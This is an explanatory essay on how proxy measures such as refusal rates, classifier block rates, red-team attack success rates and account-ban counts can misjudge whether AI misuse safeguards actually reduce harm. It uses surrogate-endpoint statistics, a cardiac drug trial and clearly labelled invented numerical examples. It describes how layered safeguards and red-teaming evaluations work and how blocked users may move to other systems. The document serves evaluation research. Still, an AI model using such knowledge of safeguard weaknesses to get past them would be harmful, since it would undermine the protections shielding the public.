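# Proxy metrics that mislead about whether deployment safeguards reduce misuse

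## What safeguard tests measure and what they stand in for

Companies add safeguards to their public AI systems to stop people from using them to build weapons, break into computers or commit fraud. The UK AI Security Institute's *Principles for evaluating misuse safeguards of frontier AI systems* define misuse safeguards as technical measures that prevent users from getting harmful information or actions from an AI system. Account bans and identity checks serve the same purpose and also count as safeguards.

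A safeguard is meant to reduce the harmful tasks that people complete with the system's help. The safeguard effect is the difference in that outcome between the same service with and without the safeguard, all else equal. Developers almost never observe this difference. They instead measure something quicker, cheaper or safer to collect, such as the share of harmful test requests that the model declines. A measure that stands in for the outcome in this way is a proxy.

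### From intention to completed harm

Misuse takes several steps. A person with a harmful aim sends a request, which a filter may block. If it doesn't, the model refuses or answers. The answer must be correct and detailed enough to be useful, and the person must apply it properly. The whole task, which may require many answers and much offline work, must also succeed. A failure at any step may end the attempt or only delay it, since the person can ask again, open a new account or switch to another company's system.

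*An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues, 2025) describes the safeguards that a hypothetical developer might place along this chain. Refusal training teaches the model to decline harmful requests. An input classifier, which is a separate program, blocks harmful requests before they reach the model, and an output classifier checks the request and answer together and blocks harmful answers. The developer logs each block, and suspends and then bans users who keep sending suspicious requests. Identity checks make it hard for banned users to get another account. Because bans and identity checks restrict users rather than filter messages, much of their effect is to prevent requests from being sent at all. Tests made of single prompts cannot measure that effect, and the paper proposes a separate evaluation for it.

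Nor can a developer test each safeguard alone and multiply the results. Alotaibi and Ahmed (2026), in *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?*, give the arithmetic for two filters that see the same input. If they let through shares p₁ and p₂ of harmful requests, the pair lets through

p₁p₂ + ρ√(p₁(1 − p₁)p₂(1 − p₂)),

where ρ is the correlation between their mistakes. Take an invented case in which each filter admits 10%. With unrelated mistakes the pair admits 1%; with a correlation of 0.5 it admits 5.5%. Alotaibi and Ahmed then put seven safeguards around two small open models from 2023. Estimates pieced together from separate measurements came out below the attack success against the assembled set in every comparison precise enough to tell. They also put the share of harmless requests refused at 60%, when the assembled set in fact refused 83%. Models that old say little about current services,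 but the formula does not depend on the model.

### Why developers do not measure the harm itself

Completed large-scale harm is rare, so a developer would need years to collect enough cases to compare. It is also hard to observe, because the people responsible conceal it and the developer's logs don't record what users do after they receive an answer. Researchers also cannot ethically cause such harm for an experiment. Vaccaro, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Human-AI Safety*, recommend using harmless tasks that require similar abilities, but warn that performance on such tasks does not always predict what happens in real situations. They also note that a large study with people can take months, and new models arrive faster than that.

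Even a careful estimate of the outcome relies on judgement where no data exist. In the calculation that Clymer and colleagues propose, experts on the threat estimate the number of attempts per year, the damage from a successful attempt and the chance of success without any AI.

### The common proxies

A hazardous-knowledge test consists of multiple-choice questions about dangerous subjects, and the score is the share the model answers correctly. The score does not measure whether the deployed system would give that knowledge to a user who asked for it.

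The refusal rate, the share of requests that the system declines, doesn't measure how much harm the answered requests could do. It is also hard to interpret without the refusal rate for harmless requests. As *Refusing Everything Looks Safe* (2026) points out, a test made only of harmful prompts cannot distinguish a model that recognises harm from one that refuses anything written in a certain form. The refusal rate also leaves out how often people make each kind of request. To estimate exposure, Yu, Engelmann and colleagues (2026), in *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?*, multiplied the share of requests that one model, Claude 3 Haiku, answered by how common such requests are in a public collection of real conversations. The model refused similar shares of requests about self-harm (97.8%) and hateful requests (95.1%), but the estimated exposure was about 1 answered request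 in 100,000 for self-harm and 7 in 100,000 for hate.

The block rate is the share of requests that a separate filter stops. It does not measure whether the senders of the other requests got anything useful, and its meaning depends on who sent the requests. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) reports that Anthropic's newer filter flagged 0.05% of real traffic, compared with 0.38% for its predecessor. The paper presents the drop as an improvement, because most of what a filter stops in ordinary traffic is likely to be innocent. The same drop on a set of harmful test prompts would be alarming, so the paper reports resistance to attack separately, based on more than 1,700 hours of work by people trying to get past the filter.

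The attack success rate is the share of harmful requests that get an answer counted as harmful, for a stated number of attempts and a stated grader. The grader is the person, program or language model that decides what counts. The rate does not measure what happens to the answer afterwards. Vaccaro and colleagues make the same criticism of red-teaming, the practice of attacking a system to find its weaknesses. They argue that the exercise stops once harmful content appears, without establishing whether a user could have put it to work.

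Counts of flagged or banned accounts are appealing because they come from real use rather than the laboratory, but they leave out everyone the developer failed to detect. Anthropic's *System Trust and Reporting* (2025) lists 690,000 banned accounts for the first half of 2025. The January edition of *System Trust and Reporting* (2026) lists 1.45 million for the second half, and Anthropic reported 11.4 million for the first half of 2026. The rise could come from more misuse, more users, better detection, or banned people returning under new names. The stated grounds for a ban also widened. The first edition lists only breaches of the Usage Policy, while the later ones add breaches of the terms of service and of the rules on supported regions. A ban may also only move the activity elsewhere. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2026) describes threat actors who work across several platforms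 and may use different AI models at different stages of an operation.

Uplift comes closest to the outcome. It measures how much better people do at a task with an AI system than with the resources they would otherwise have. Vaccaro and colleagues express it as performance with the AI divided by performance without it, so a ratio of 1 means the AI didn't help. The tasks tested are safe substitutes for dangerous ones, and measuring uplift on them doesn't establish whether the advantage carries over to the dangerous task.

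### Ranking models and judging a safeguard

Developers and researchers use these numbers to compare how dangerous different models are and to judge how much a given safeguard reduces misuse. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, note that attack success rates are routinely used to support both kinds of claim. They treat an observed rate as an estimate of an underlying quantity that depends on the attacker's goals, the conditions of the attack and the definition of success. Two rates can be compared only if their underlying quantities are comparable and the test measures each one validly. Their analogy for an invalid comparison is a drug trial that compares two-year survival under a new treatment with three-year survival under the old one, a mismatch that a larger sample would not fix.

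A proxy that ranks models correctly can still misjudge a safeguard, because judging a safeguard requires the change in the proxy to match the change in the outcome. The two changes can differ in size, and Yu and colleagues note that halving a toxicity score need not halve the harm. They can also differ in direction. In what statisticians call the surrogate paradox, a treatment improves a proxy that is associated with better outcomes but makes the outcome itself worse. Finally, misuse may fall by about as much as the proxy suggests, but because of something other than the safeguard, such as a new model released in the same week. These errors of size, direction and attribution are separate, so evidence of one is not evidence of the others.

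The model that Clymer and colleagues propose shows what judging a safeguard would take. For any version of the service they write the expected yearly harm as

R = a × D × ∫ p(t) f(t) dt.

Here a is the number of attempts per year and D is the damage from a successful one. The function f(t) describes how much time people are prepared to invest, and p(t) is the chance of success for someone who invests time t. Safeguards are modelled as a delay E(r), which a red team records as the extra time needed to get r requests past them. Someone who would make Q requests a day without safeguards now needs r/Q + E(r) days, instead of r/Q, to reach the same chance of success. Suppose a user needs 50 answers and can get ten a day, so the work takes five days. If safeguards add 20 days, the user reaches the same chance of success on day 25, and everyone who would have given up before then drops out.

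Clymer and colleagues apply the formula to a world without the assistant, to the assistant without safeguards and to the assistant with them. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that these come to 2, 10 and 4 successful attempts a year. The safeguards then prevent 6 successful attempts a year (10 minus 4). The uplift of the protected service is the 2 it adds to what would have happened without the assistant (4 minus 2). A weak model with no safeguards could have the same uplift, so an uplift study that never tests the unprotected version cannot measure the safeguards' effect, however well it is run.

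The calculation rests on the strong assumptions that the assistant affects risk only through the time an attempt takes, and that users facing safeguards send the same requests in the same order as they would without them. Clymer and colleagues call it a toy model with highly uncertain parameters. It is useful here for identifying which quantities a developer has to compare.

### Knowledge, defence and harm in FUSE

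*FUSE* (Jin, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) shows how far apart the links of the chain can be by measuring several of them on the same twelve commercial models, in chemistry and biology. It measured knowledge with 3,773 four-choice questions, most of them on general science and only 304 on a specific hazard, and scored the models on a scale that adjusts for question difficulty and has its average at zero. An automated red-teamer tested each model's defences in 298 five-round scenarios, and a language model graded how well the tested model resisted. To measure harm, the study used 200 open-ended questions and recorded how often no compliant answer came back, and how actionable the compliant answers were.

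| Model | Knowledge (mean of biology and chemistry) | Defence (0–100) | No compliant answer | Severity of answers given (0–100) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 | +0.14 | 89.9 | 14.0% | 73.9 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | +0.13 | 60.2 | 1.0% | 74.3 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | +0.37 | 99.6 | 18.0% | 78.0 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | −3.07 | 65.3 | 0.0% | 69.6 |

Claude Opus 4 and DeepSeek-V3 have almost the same knowledge scores but differ by 29.7 points in defence. Claude Opus 4.8 ties for the best defence of the twelve models, yet when it does answer, its answers are the most actionable. Jin and colleagues conclude that knowledge alone overstates risk, because a model with the relevant knowledge may refuse to share it, and that defence alone understates risk, because a model that refuses most requests may still give a few highly actionable answers. Severity alone is not a measure of risk either, since it covers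 only the answers a model gives. Across the twelve models, the rank correlations between the three measures ranged from 0.33 to 0.56, and none remained significant after correction for multiple tests. This sample is too small to show that the stages are unrelated, but it does show that one stage does not determine another. Jin and colleagues report the three measures separately, with no total score. In *EvalSafetyGap*, a survey of 373 studies, Ulurmak and Kurban (2026) also argue against combining capability, robust behaviour and a company's disclosures into a single safety score.

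The defence column combines the effects of the model and whatever the company has put around it. In 67.8% of the turns with Claude Opus 4 there was no reply, which Jin and colleagues take as a sign of a filter outside the model, and their scoring counts a missing reply as a successful defence. When they kept only the scenarios with at least one visible reply, the model's score fell from 89.9 to 72.8. DeepSeek-V3 always replied and stayed at 60.2, so the gap between the two shrank from 29.7 points to 12.6. The treatment of missing replies can also change which of two models looks safer. On expected harm, which multiplies the share of questions answered by the severity of the answers, GPT-3.5 Turbo scores 69.6, while Claude Opus 4.8 scores 63.9 if missing replies count as safe and 77.2 if only visible refusals do.

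The 17-point drop for Claude Opus 4 may not be the effect of its filter. The scenarios in which the model replied may differ in kind from those in which the filter blocked a reply, and Jin and colleagues had no way to run the same model with the filter switched off. They are similarly careful with their grader. It put the answers in roughly the same order as three human experts did but scored them about 20 points higher, so they use it to rank models and not to measure absolute risk.

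## Theory: how a proxy can rank models correctly and misjudge a safeguard

Medical researchers often cannot wait for the outcome they care about, such as death or disability, so they measure something that changes sooner. They call this proxy a surrogate endpoint. In some trials they later measured the outcome too, and in a few of those they found that the proxy had misled them.

### A proxy that failed in a heart trial

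Heart attack survivors who have frequent extra heartbeats that begin in the lower chambers of the heart are more likely to die suddenly. By the 1980s doctors had drugs that could suppress the extra beats, but they did not know whether the drugs also prevented deaths. The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial tested this. According to its *Preliminary report* (1989), the researchers recruited 2,309 patients who had at least six extra beats an hour but mild symptoms or none. One of three drugs suppressed the extra beats in 1,727 of them (75%), and the researchers then randomly assigned those patients to an active drug or a placebo.

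Two of the drugs, encainide and flecainide, raised the death rate. Over an average of ten months, 56 of the 730 patients taking them died (7.7%), compared with 22 of the 725 patients taking a placebo (3.0%). The relative risk was 2.5 (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 4.5). The drugs also increased the events they were supposed to prevent. Among patients taking them, 33 died of an irregular heartbeat or survived a cardiac arrest, compared with 9 taking a placebo. The researchers stopped this part of the trial. NEJM Journal Watch (1991) gives the final count as 63 deaths among 755 patients on the two drugs and 26 among 743 on placebo.

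The comparison included only patients whose extra heartbeats had already responded to a drug, so the drugs failed despite improving the proxy. Among untreated patients, counting extra beats correctly identified those in greater danger, but it was a misleading measure of whether the treatment helped. A doctor without a placebo group would have struggled to notice, because some heart attack survivors die anyway and the heart monitor would have shown an improvement.

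An AI developer faces the same difficulty with models in place of patients and a safeguard in place of the drug.

*Artificial intelligence surrogates for treatment effect estimation with before-and-after data* (Dean, Neufeld and colleagues, 2026) also mentions bisphosphonates, which increase bone density but raise the risk of atypical fractures. This example is weaker than the heart trial because an added risk of one type of fracture doesn't show that the drugs do more harm than good overall. The paper also notes that many drugs US regulators approved early based on a proxy never received full approval. These examples don't establish how often proxies fail in medicine, let alone in AI, but the heart trial proves that a plausible proxy can indicate the wrong direction of an effect.

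### Prentice's criterion and the surrogate paradox

In the year of the trial's first report, the statistician Ross Prentice proposed a formal test of when a proxy can replace an outcome. Molenberghs (2022), in *The Statistical Evaluation of Surrogate Endpoints in Clinical Trials*, gives the definition: testing whether a treatment has no effect on the proxy must be equivalent to testing whether it has no effect on the outcome. To apply it, statisticians check four conditions:

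- the treatment affects the outcome;
- the treatment affects the proxy;
- the proxy predicts the outcome;
- once the proxy is known, the treatment gives no further information about the outcome.

The fourth condition is that the outcome Y is independent of the treatment Z given the proxy S. In a misuse setting, S might be whether the system refuses a user and Y whether that user completes a harmful task. The condition then requires refused users to complete tasks equally often with and without the safeguard, and likewise for users who get an answer. Checking this requires outcome data for the treatment being evaluated, which the proxy was supposed to make unnecessary.

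Meeting the four conditions also does not prove that the treatment changes the outcome by changing the proxy. *Bayesian meta‐analytical methods to incorporate multiple surrogate endpoints in drug development process* explains that the statistical model behind these conditions leaves out common causes of the proxy and the outcome. Comparing people who happen to have the same proxy value is different from setting the proxy to that value by experiment. For example, users who receive a refusal may differ from users who receive an answer in ways that affect what they do next.

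In *Criteria for surrogate end points*, Chen, Geng and Jia (2007) examined three established definitions of a good proxy. They found that under each one, a treatment can improve the proxy, and the proxy can improve the outcome, yet the treatment can still make the outcome worse. They named this the surrogate paradox. Because of it, we can't work out the direction of a treatment's effect on the outcome by multiplying the signs of the treatment's effect on the proxy and the proxy's effect on the outcome.

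Their version assumes that the proxy affects the outcome. The looser version requires only that the two be correlated. It is easier to produce and closer to what developers usually know about their measures.

### Three ways in which the effect can reverse

VanderWeele (2013), in *Surrogate measures and consistent surrogates*, traced the paradox to three sources. *Developing retinal biomarkers of neurological disease*, an article on eye measurements as signs of brain disease, turns them into questions to ask about any proxy. Might the treatment harm the outcome by a path that bypasses the proxy? Might a common cause produce the link between proxy and outcome? Might the treatment change the proxy in some people while the proxy affects the outcome in others? A researcher who can answer "probably not" to all three has some reason to trust the proxy, although the answers rest on judgement.

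An intervention can affect the outcome in ways the proxy doesn't measure. A heart drug, for example, could suppress extra beats and also injure the heart in some unrelated way. For safeguards, the obvious example is displacement, in which blocked users move to another system or method. A filter can lower the share of harmful requests that get an answer, which is what the developer measures, while some blocked users complete their task elsewhere. OpenAI's threat reports describe people who already work across several platforms, so displacement is a realistic possibility, but the reports don't establish how many blocked users move. Unmeasured effects can also be beneficial. If bans and identity checks keep people from sending requests at all, the proxy understates what the developer has achieved.

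**A proxy and an outcome can share a common cause.** Suppose that careful companies train their models to refuse more and also check their customers' identities, while careless companies do neither. Services with high refusal rates will then have less misuse, even if only the identity checks reduce it. A careless company that only raised its refusal rate to the careful companies' level would see little benefit. A user's determination can also be a common cause. A determined person tries more often to get an answer and works harder on the task afterwards, so comparing answered and refused users will exaggerate how much the answers helped. On its own, a common cause makes the proxy uninformative about the safeguard's effect. The effect can reverse only if the proxy also influences the outcome in the opposite direction to the correlation.

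Most of the people a filter stops may be curious or careless users who would never have carried out anything harmful, while the few who would have may get through. Counting every refusal as equally valuable would then overstate how much harm the filter prevents. This can happen even if nobody who is refused finds another route, and even if a refusal does prevent harm whenever it stops a capable user.

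### An invented example with 1,000 requesters

The numbers in this example are invented. A thousand people with harmful aims use an AI system, of whom 800 are casual and 200 are persistent. If the system answers, 1% of the casual users and 20% of the persistent users complete their task. Nobody completes a task without an answer.

Models A, B and C answer 40%, 70% and 100% of the people in each of two groups, 800 casual users and 200 persistent users. Among those who get an answer, 1% of casual users and 20% of persistent users complete their tasks. With model C, that is 8 casual users and 40 persistent users, or 48 in total. The totals for A and B are 40% and 70% of that number. The share of people who get an answer therefore ranks the three models correctly, because it is proportional to the number who complete their tasks.

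The developer of model C now adds a safeguard. It leaves 10% of casual users and 95% of persistent users with an answer.

| Service | Casual users answered | Persistent users answered | Total answered | Completed tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 320 | 80 | 400 | 19.2 |
| Model B | 560 | 140 | 700 | 33.6 |
| Model C | 800 | 200 | 1,000 | 48.0 |
| Model C with safeguard | 80 | 190 | 270 | 38.8 |
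| Model C with safeguard and displacement | 80 | 190 | 270 | 49.6 |

The safeguard reduces the number of people with an answer by 73%, from 1,000 to 270, but reduces completed tasks by only 19%, from 48 to 38.8. Someone who relied on the pattern across the three models would expect 270 answers to yield about 13 completed tasks and credit the safeguard with preventing 35, when it prevents 9.2. The protected version of C looks safer than model A by the proxy, even though it is more dangerous than model B by the outcome.

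The reason is that the three models differ in how many people they answer, while the safeguard also changes which people get an answer. For N people, the change in completed tasks is

ΔY = N × [s̄ × Δā + Cov(s, Δa)].

Here s is a person's chance of success if answered, and s̄ is its average, 4.8%. Δa is the change in that person's chance of getting an answer, and Δā is its average, a fall of 73 percentage points. The covariance measures whether the people who lose access are the ones who would have succeeded. The first term gives −35.0 tasks, which is the naive prediction. The covariance term gives +25.8, because the people most likely to succeed lost the least access, so the total is −9.2. The covariance is zero between the three models because each treats both groups alike, so comparing them could not have revealed the problem.

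The common-cause error appears in the same numbers. With the safeguard in place, 38.8 of the 270 people who get an answer, or 14.4%, complete their task. A developer who applied that rate to the 730 refused users would conclude that the safeguard had prevented about 105 completed tasks, more than twice the total without any safeguard. The error comes from treating the refused users, who are nearly all casual, like the persistent users who got through.

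So far the proxy is wrong only about the size of the effect, but displacement can also reverse the direction. Suppose 10% of the 720 blocked casual users move to an unguarded system and 15% of them succeed there. These 72 people complete 10.8 tasks, which brings the total to 49.6. The safeguard has then cut answers by 73% but slightly increased harm.

The break-even point is the share d of blocked casual users whose successes elsewhere cancel the 9.2 tasks that the safeguard prevented:

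720 × d × 0.15 = 9.2, so d ≈ 8.5%.

About 61 people are enough. This low figure depends heavily on the assumption that casual users succeed fifteen times as often on the other system as they did on model C. If their success rate stayed at 1%, all 720 could move and they would complete only 7.2 tasks, bringing the total to 46. In general, displacement can raise harm above its original level only if at least some blocked users do better elsewhere than they would have done on the original system without the safeguard. Otherwise, it can at most cancel the safeguard's benefit. Users could do better elsewhere if they had been using a general assistant out of convenience and the refusal led them to a specialised tool.

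A reversal can also happen without displacement. Suppose the developer of model B, which refuses 30% of both groups, replaces its refusals with the safeguard from model C. Answers fall from 700 to 270, but completed tasks rise from 33.6 to 38.8, because the new safeguard stops many more casual users but lets through 50 persistent users whom the old one refused. The outcome gets worse even though the new safeguard reduces the number of answers and an answer still raises the average person's chance of success. This is the paradox in the strict form that Chen and colleagues described.

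*Novel Criteria to Exclude the Surrogate Paradox and Their Optimalities* (2016) finds mathematically that the average effect of the proxy on the outcome must exceed a certain threshold, not just be positive, to exclude the paradox. The example also helps to explain this result, since the first term in the formula above must outweigh the covariance.

### Four levels of validity

*When Can You Ship on Evals Alone?* (Schultzberg, 2026) distinguishes four things researchers may mean when they call a test "valid". Schultzberg, who works at the music service Spotify, writes about changes to AI products, such as a new prompt or model, that companies would like to release after an automated test without first trying them on users. The same distinctions apply to safeguards.

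| Level | What researchers compare | Equivalent question about misuse |
|---|---|---|
| Output-level | A grader's verdicts and human verdicts on single answers | Does the grader recognise a harmful answer as an expert would? |
| Cross-system | Test scores and outside assessments of different models | Do models with higher attack success rates lead to more completed harmful tasks? |
| Unit-level | The proxy and the outcome for each user within one trial | Do refusals account for the whole effect of this safeguard on users? |
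| Trial-level | Changes in the proxy and in the outcome over many interventions | Do safeguards that lower the attack success rate more also prevent more harmful tasks? |

A developer needs cross-system (here, cross-model) validity to rank models, but trial-level (or intervention-level) validity to judge a safeguard. Schultzberg observes that researchers usually check a test at the output and cross-system levels, although a decision about a change depends on the trial level. A laboratory test normally cannot establish validity at the unit level, which comes from Prentice, because the test scores answers while the outcome concerns people, so no single user has both on record.

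Schultzberg's Proposition 1 shows that a proxy can fully explain how each intervention works without predicting which interventions work best, and can also predict which work best without fully explaining how each one works. He proves this with two artificial cases.

In the first, Prentice's conditions hold perfectly within every intervention. Let Z be 1 for users who receive the change and 0 for the others. In intervention i the proxy and the outcome are

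S = δᵢZ + noise, Y = bᵢS + noise.

The treatment Z affects the outcome only through the proxy S, so once S is known, Z adds no information about the outcome. Let δᵢ be 1 or 2 with equal probability, let cᵢ be +1 or −1 with equal probability and independently of δᵢ, and set bᵢ = cᵢ/δᵢ. Intervention i then changes the proxy by δᵢ and the outcome by bᵢ × δᵢ = cᵢ. A new intervention has a one-half chance of harming the outcome however much it improves the proxy, because an extra unit of the proxy helps in some interventions and hurts in others.

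The second case has the same treatment effects on both measures, while Prentice's fourth condition fails:

S = δᵢZ + noise, Y = δᵢZ + separate noise.

Averaged over many users, the treatment changes the proxy S and the outcome Y by the same amount, δᵢ, so the effect on the proxy predicts the effect on the outcome exactly. But for a single user, S is only an imprecise sign of what the treatment did, so even when S is known, knowing whether the user received the treatment still helps to predict Y.

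These cases prove that a proxy can have one type of validity and none of the other. They do not show that this is common, and the first case relies on a proxy whose influence changes sign at random. Still, even if a developer has shown that one filter's whole effect comes through its refusals, that finding does not establish whether the next filter with a higher refusal rate will prevent more harm.

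Schultzberg also explains how a proxy can correlate strongly with an outcome across models without predicting changes in that outcome. For example, there might be two classes of intervention, within each of which changes in the proxy and changes in the outcome are unrelated and each have a variance of 1. The first class averages −3 on both measures and the second averages +3. If a researcher pools the classes, the distance between them adds 9 to each variance and creates a covariance of 9. The squared correlation is then 9² / (10 × 10) = 0.81, although it is zero within each class.

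He calls validating tests across models the extreme case of this mistake, because it pools systems of very different ability and then applies the result to small changes in one product. Across models that range from old and weak to new and strong, a misuse test may correlate strongly with real danger only because both rise with ability. Adding a filter to one of those models does not change its underlying ability, so the correlation may have no bearing on what the filter does.

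Measuring one safeguard's effects on both the proxy and the outcome does not solve the problem either. Margueritte, Krijthe and colleagues (2026), in *Learning plug-in surrogate endpoints for randomized experiments*, point out that under mild assumptions almost anything a treatment affects can be rescaled to match its average effect on the outcome. In the invented example, a developer could multiply the 73% fall in answers by 0.26 and get the correct 19% fall in completed tasks. But if a safeguard refused 73% of both groups, completed tasks would fall by 73% and the right multiplier would be 1. Only a set of comparable past changes, with both effects measured for each, can show whether one multiplier works for all of them.

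### Conditions that rule out the paradox

Under certain assumptions, an improvement in the proxy guarantees that the outcome gets no worse. *Meta-Analysis of High-Dimensional Surrogate Markers* (2026) states one set of these assumptions, from earlier work by Parast and colleagues. Here S is the proxy and Y is the outcome, higher values of both are better, and the subscripts 1 and 0 denote the service with and without the safeguard.

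- Better values of the proxy go with better outcomes: P(Y > y | S = s) rises with s in both arms.
- The safeguard improves the proxy across its whole range, and not only on average: P(S₁ > s) ≥ P(S₀ > s) for every s.
- Among people with the same value of the proxy, outcomes are at least as good with the safeguard as without it: P(Y₁ > y | S₁ = s) ≥ P(Y₀ > y | S₀ = s) for every s.

People in the safeguard arm do at least as well as people in the other arm with the same proxy values (the third condition). The safeguard arm also has better proxy values (the second), and better values go with better outcomes (the first), so the safeguard arm must do at least as well overall.

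In the invented example, the third condition fails even when nobody moves to another system, although the safeguard does reduce harm in that case. Among people who get an answer from model C, 4.8% complete their task when the safeguard is off and 14.4% when it is on, because the safeguard stops most of the casual users. The conditions are sufficient but not necessary, and a safeguard that stops casual users more easily than persistent ones will tend to violate them whether or not it works. Meeting them can therefore reassure a developer, but a failure does not establish that the safeguard is harmful.

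VanderWeele's own criterion handles this better, because it compares people who share the same background characteristics, w. *On the Individual Surrogate Paradox* (2017) sets two requirements for every w. The expected outcome must not get worse as the treatment is added or the proxy improves, and the treatment must not make good values of the proxy less likely. If w records whether a user is casual or persistent, the safeguard on model C meets both requirements as long as nobody moves elsewhere. Persistent users who get an answer succeed 20% of the time in either arm, and refusals become more common for both casual and persistent users. If some refused users do move, the first requirement fails, because a refused casual user then completes the task 1.5% of the time (a 10% chance of moving times a 15% chance of success), compared with 1% for a casual user who gets an answer. Replacing model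 B's refusals fails the second requirement, because persistent users become less likely to meet a refusal.

To use this criterion, a developer would have to know how determined each user is, and people who intend harm have good reason to hide it. Account age or the number of repeated requests might be a rough guide, but users with identical records may still differ in skill and motive.

Randomly switching the safeguard on for some users and off for others would not solve the problem. Margueritte and colleagues explain that randomising a treatment removes common causes of the treatment and the outcome, but not common causes of the proxy and the outcome. Users' persistence, for example, would still affect who gets an answer. If the developer could observe completed tasks, the experiment would measure the safeguard's effect directly. Otherwise, it would measure only the effect on the proxy.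 *Novel Criteria to Exclude the Surrogate Paradox and Their Optimalities* calls the conditions that Chen and colleagues proposed untestable because they involve unmeasured causes. It notes that another set of conditions requires outcomes from both arms, which researchers who rely on a proxy generally lack.

Missing outcomes are a bigger problem in studies of misuse than in medical trials. A hospital can follow up a patient who stops taking a drug, but an AI developer usually cannot track a blocked user who leaves. The missing outcomes therefore belong largely to refused users, the group in which displacement of misuse to other tools would show up. Users may also change their behaviour once they learn how a safeguard responds, so a condition that held in the first month may not hold in the sixth.

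Success on average can also leave some groups worse off. *On the Individual Surrogate Paradox* shows that VanderWeele's criterion and several others cannot exclude a reversal for some individuals, because these criteria concern whole populations. This matters for misuse if some people cause far more harm than others. A safeguard could prevent many minor frauds but push one highly capable person towards a more useful tool, and a count that weighted all completed tasks equally would show an improvement.

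*A Distributionally Robust Framework for Safe and Generalizable Utilization of Surrogate Markers* (Liu, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) starts from the fact that nobody can observe the same person both with and without a treatment, so even a perfect trial leaves open how the treatment's effects on the proxy and on the outcome are related in individuals. The method covers a range of possible relationships consistent with the trial data and selects the way of using the proxy that performs best in the worst case. When the data are compatible with the proxy and the outcome moving in opposite directions, the method gives the proxy less weight, and in the extreme case ignores it.

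This caution still requires a trial that recorded both the proxy and the outcome. Writing about AI models' predictions in medicine, Dean and colleagues similarly point out that a measure can predict an outcome very well in untreated patients but fail to reflect what a treatment changes, and that researchers cannot test for this without outcomes from treated patients. When Dean and colleagues doubt their assumptions, they correct the estimate with a small number of observed outcomes. A developer's sample would have to come from volunteers on harmless tasks, so the correction would have the weakness that Vaccaro and colleagues warn about in such tasks.

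## Observational comparisons between models and over time

Researchers who cannot run an experiment often make observational comparisons, such as comparing models that have a safeguard with models that don't, or one service before and after its developer added a safeguard. These comparisons are observational because developers rather than researchers decided which models got the safeguard and when. The developers' reasons may be related to misuse.

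### Confounding by indication

Patients who receive a drug are often sicker than patients who don't, so a drug that helps can still be associated with worse outcomes. Medical statisticians call this confounding by indication. The same bias arises when AI developers put safeguards on the systems they think most dangerous. *What we learned mapping a year’s worth of AI-enabled cyber threats* (2026), for example, describes cyber safeguards that Anthropic built for its most capable models.

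In an invented example, ten models have safeguards and ten do not. Among capable models, 30% of harmful attempts succeed without safeguards and 15% succeed with them. Among weak models, the figures are 4% and 2%. The safeguards therefore halve the success rate of harmful attempts in both tiers. But eight of the ten models with safeguards are capable, compared with two of the ten without safeguards.

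| | With safeguards | Without safeguards |
|---|---|---|
| Capable models | 8 models, 15% | 2 models, 30% |
| Weak models | 2 models, 2% | 8 models, 4% |
| Average of the ten | 12.4% | 9.2% |

The average is 0.8 × 15 + 0.2 × 2 = 12.4% for the safeguarded models and 0.2 × 30 + 0.8 × 4 = 9.2% for the unguarded ones, so the safeguards look harmful. But without their safeguards, the safeguarded models would average 0.8 × 30 + 0.2 × 4 = 24.8%, which is 15.6 points worse than the unguarded group. The safeguards remove 12.4 of those points, and the remaining 3.2 look like harm in the simple comparison.

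Comparing like with like repairs this. The researcher takes the difference within each tier and then averages the differences, using the same weights for both groups:

effect = Σₖ P(k) × (average with safeguards in tier k − average without safeguards in tier k),

where P(k) is the share of all models in tier k. Half of the twenty models are in each tier, so the effect is 0.5 × (15 − 30) + 0.5 × (2 − 4) = −8.5 points, from 17% to 8.5%. A comparison that reverses when one divides the data into groups is an instance of Simpson's paradox.

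### What grouping by capability leaves unsolved

Comparing models within capability tiers works only if the safeguarded and unguarded models in each tier are alike in everything else that affects harmful success. Suppose the capable tier contains very strong models, with 40% harmful success when unguarded, and moderately strong ones, with 20%. If all eight safeguarded models are very strong, the two unguarded ones are moderately strong, and the safeguards reduce harmful success to 20%, both groups have the same rate and the comparison shows no effect. Finer tiers would help, but with twenty models, the tiers would soon have too few models to compare. If every very strong model has a safeguard, there is no unguarded model of the same strength to compare it with.

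Researchers must also measure capability separately from the safeguard. If they test the deployed service with its safeguards on, a strong filter lowers the capability rating. Suppose they therefore misclassify four of the eight capable safeguarded models as weak. The weak tier then has six safeguarded models, which average 10.7%, compared with 4% for the unguarded ones. The safeguards again look harmful.

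*Validity Threats for Foundation Model Research* (König, Pawelczyk and colleagues, 2026) discusses the general problem for studies that compare published AI models to learn which training choices improve them. Its reasoning also applies to safeguards, though it doesn't discuss them. An observational study can estimate the effect of a change only if the models that got the change and those that didn't are exchangeable, meaning that whether a model got the change is unrelated to how it would have turned out with or without it. Researchers can't test this assumption with observational data alone. They can correct for a known difference between the groups only if they have data on it, and developers often keep training details secret.

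König and colleagues discuss calendar time as one of several confounders. Newer model families need much less computing power to reach a given benchmark score, but over the same years developers have increasingly chosen training data that resemble the benchmark tasks, so better architectures may not explain the whole gain. A comparison of older unguarded models with newer safeguarded ones would have the same weakness. The newer models also differ in ability, training data and users, so a difference in misuse may have little to do with the safeguard.

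Confounding can also make safeguards look more effective than they are. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) covers operations that the company stopped between December 2025 and August 2026. The people behind them used its Haiku, Sonnet and Opus models. Anthropic describes its Fable and Mythos models as having safeguards that greatly reduce their ability to do harmful cyber tasks. These models appear in only one case, an attempt to copy a model's abilities by training another on its answers. The safeguards may explain this, but so might fewer users, a shorter time on the market, a higher price or misuse that nobody noticed. Separating these explanations would require knowing how many people used each model, for how long, and what share of its misuse the company detects.

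### Quality and refusal in compressed models

Even without confounding, a comparison that pools many models can mislead if a change affects different models differently. König and colleagues note that conclusions about training data can flip when other settings change, and that averaging over model families hides this.

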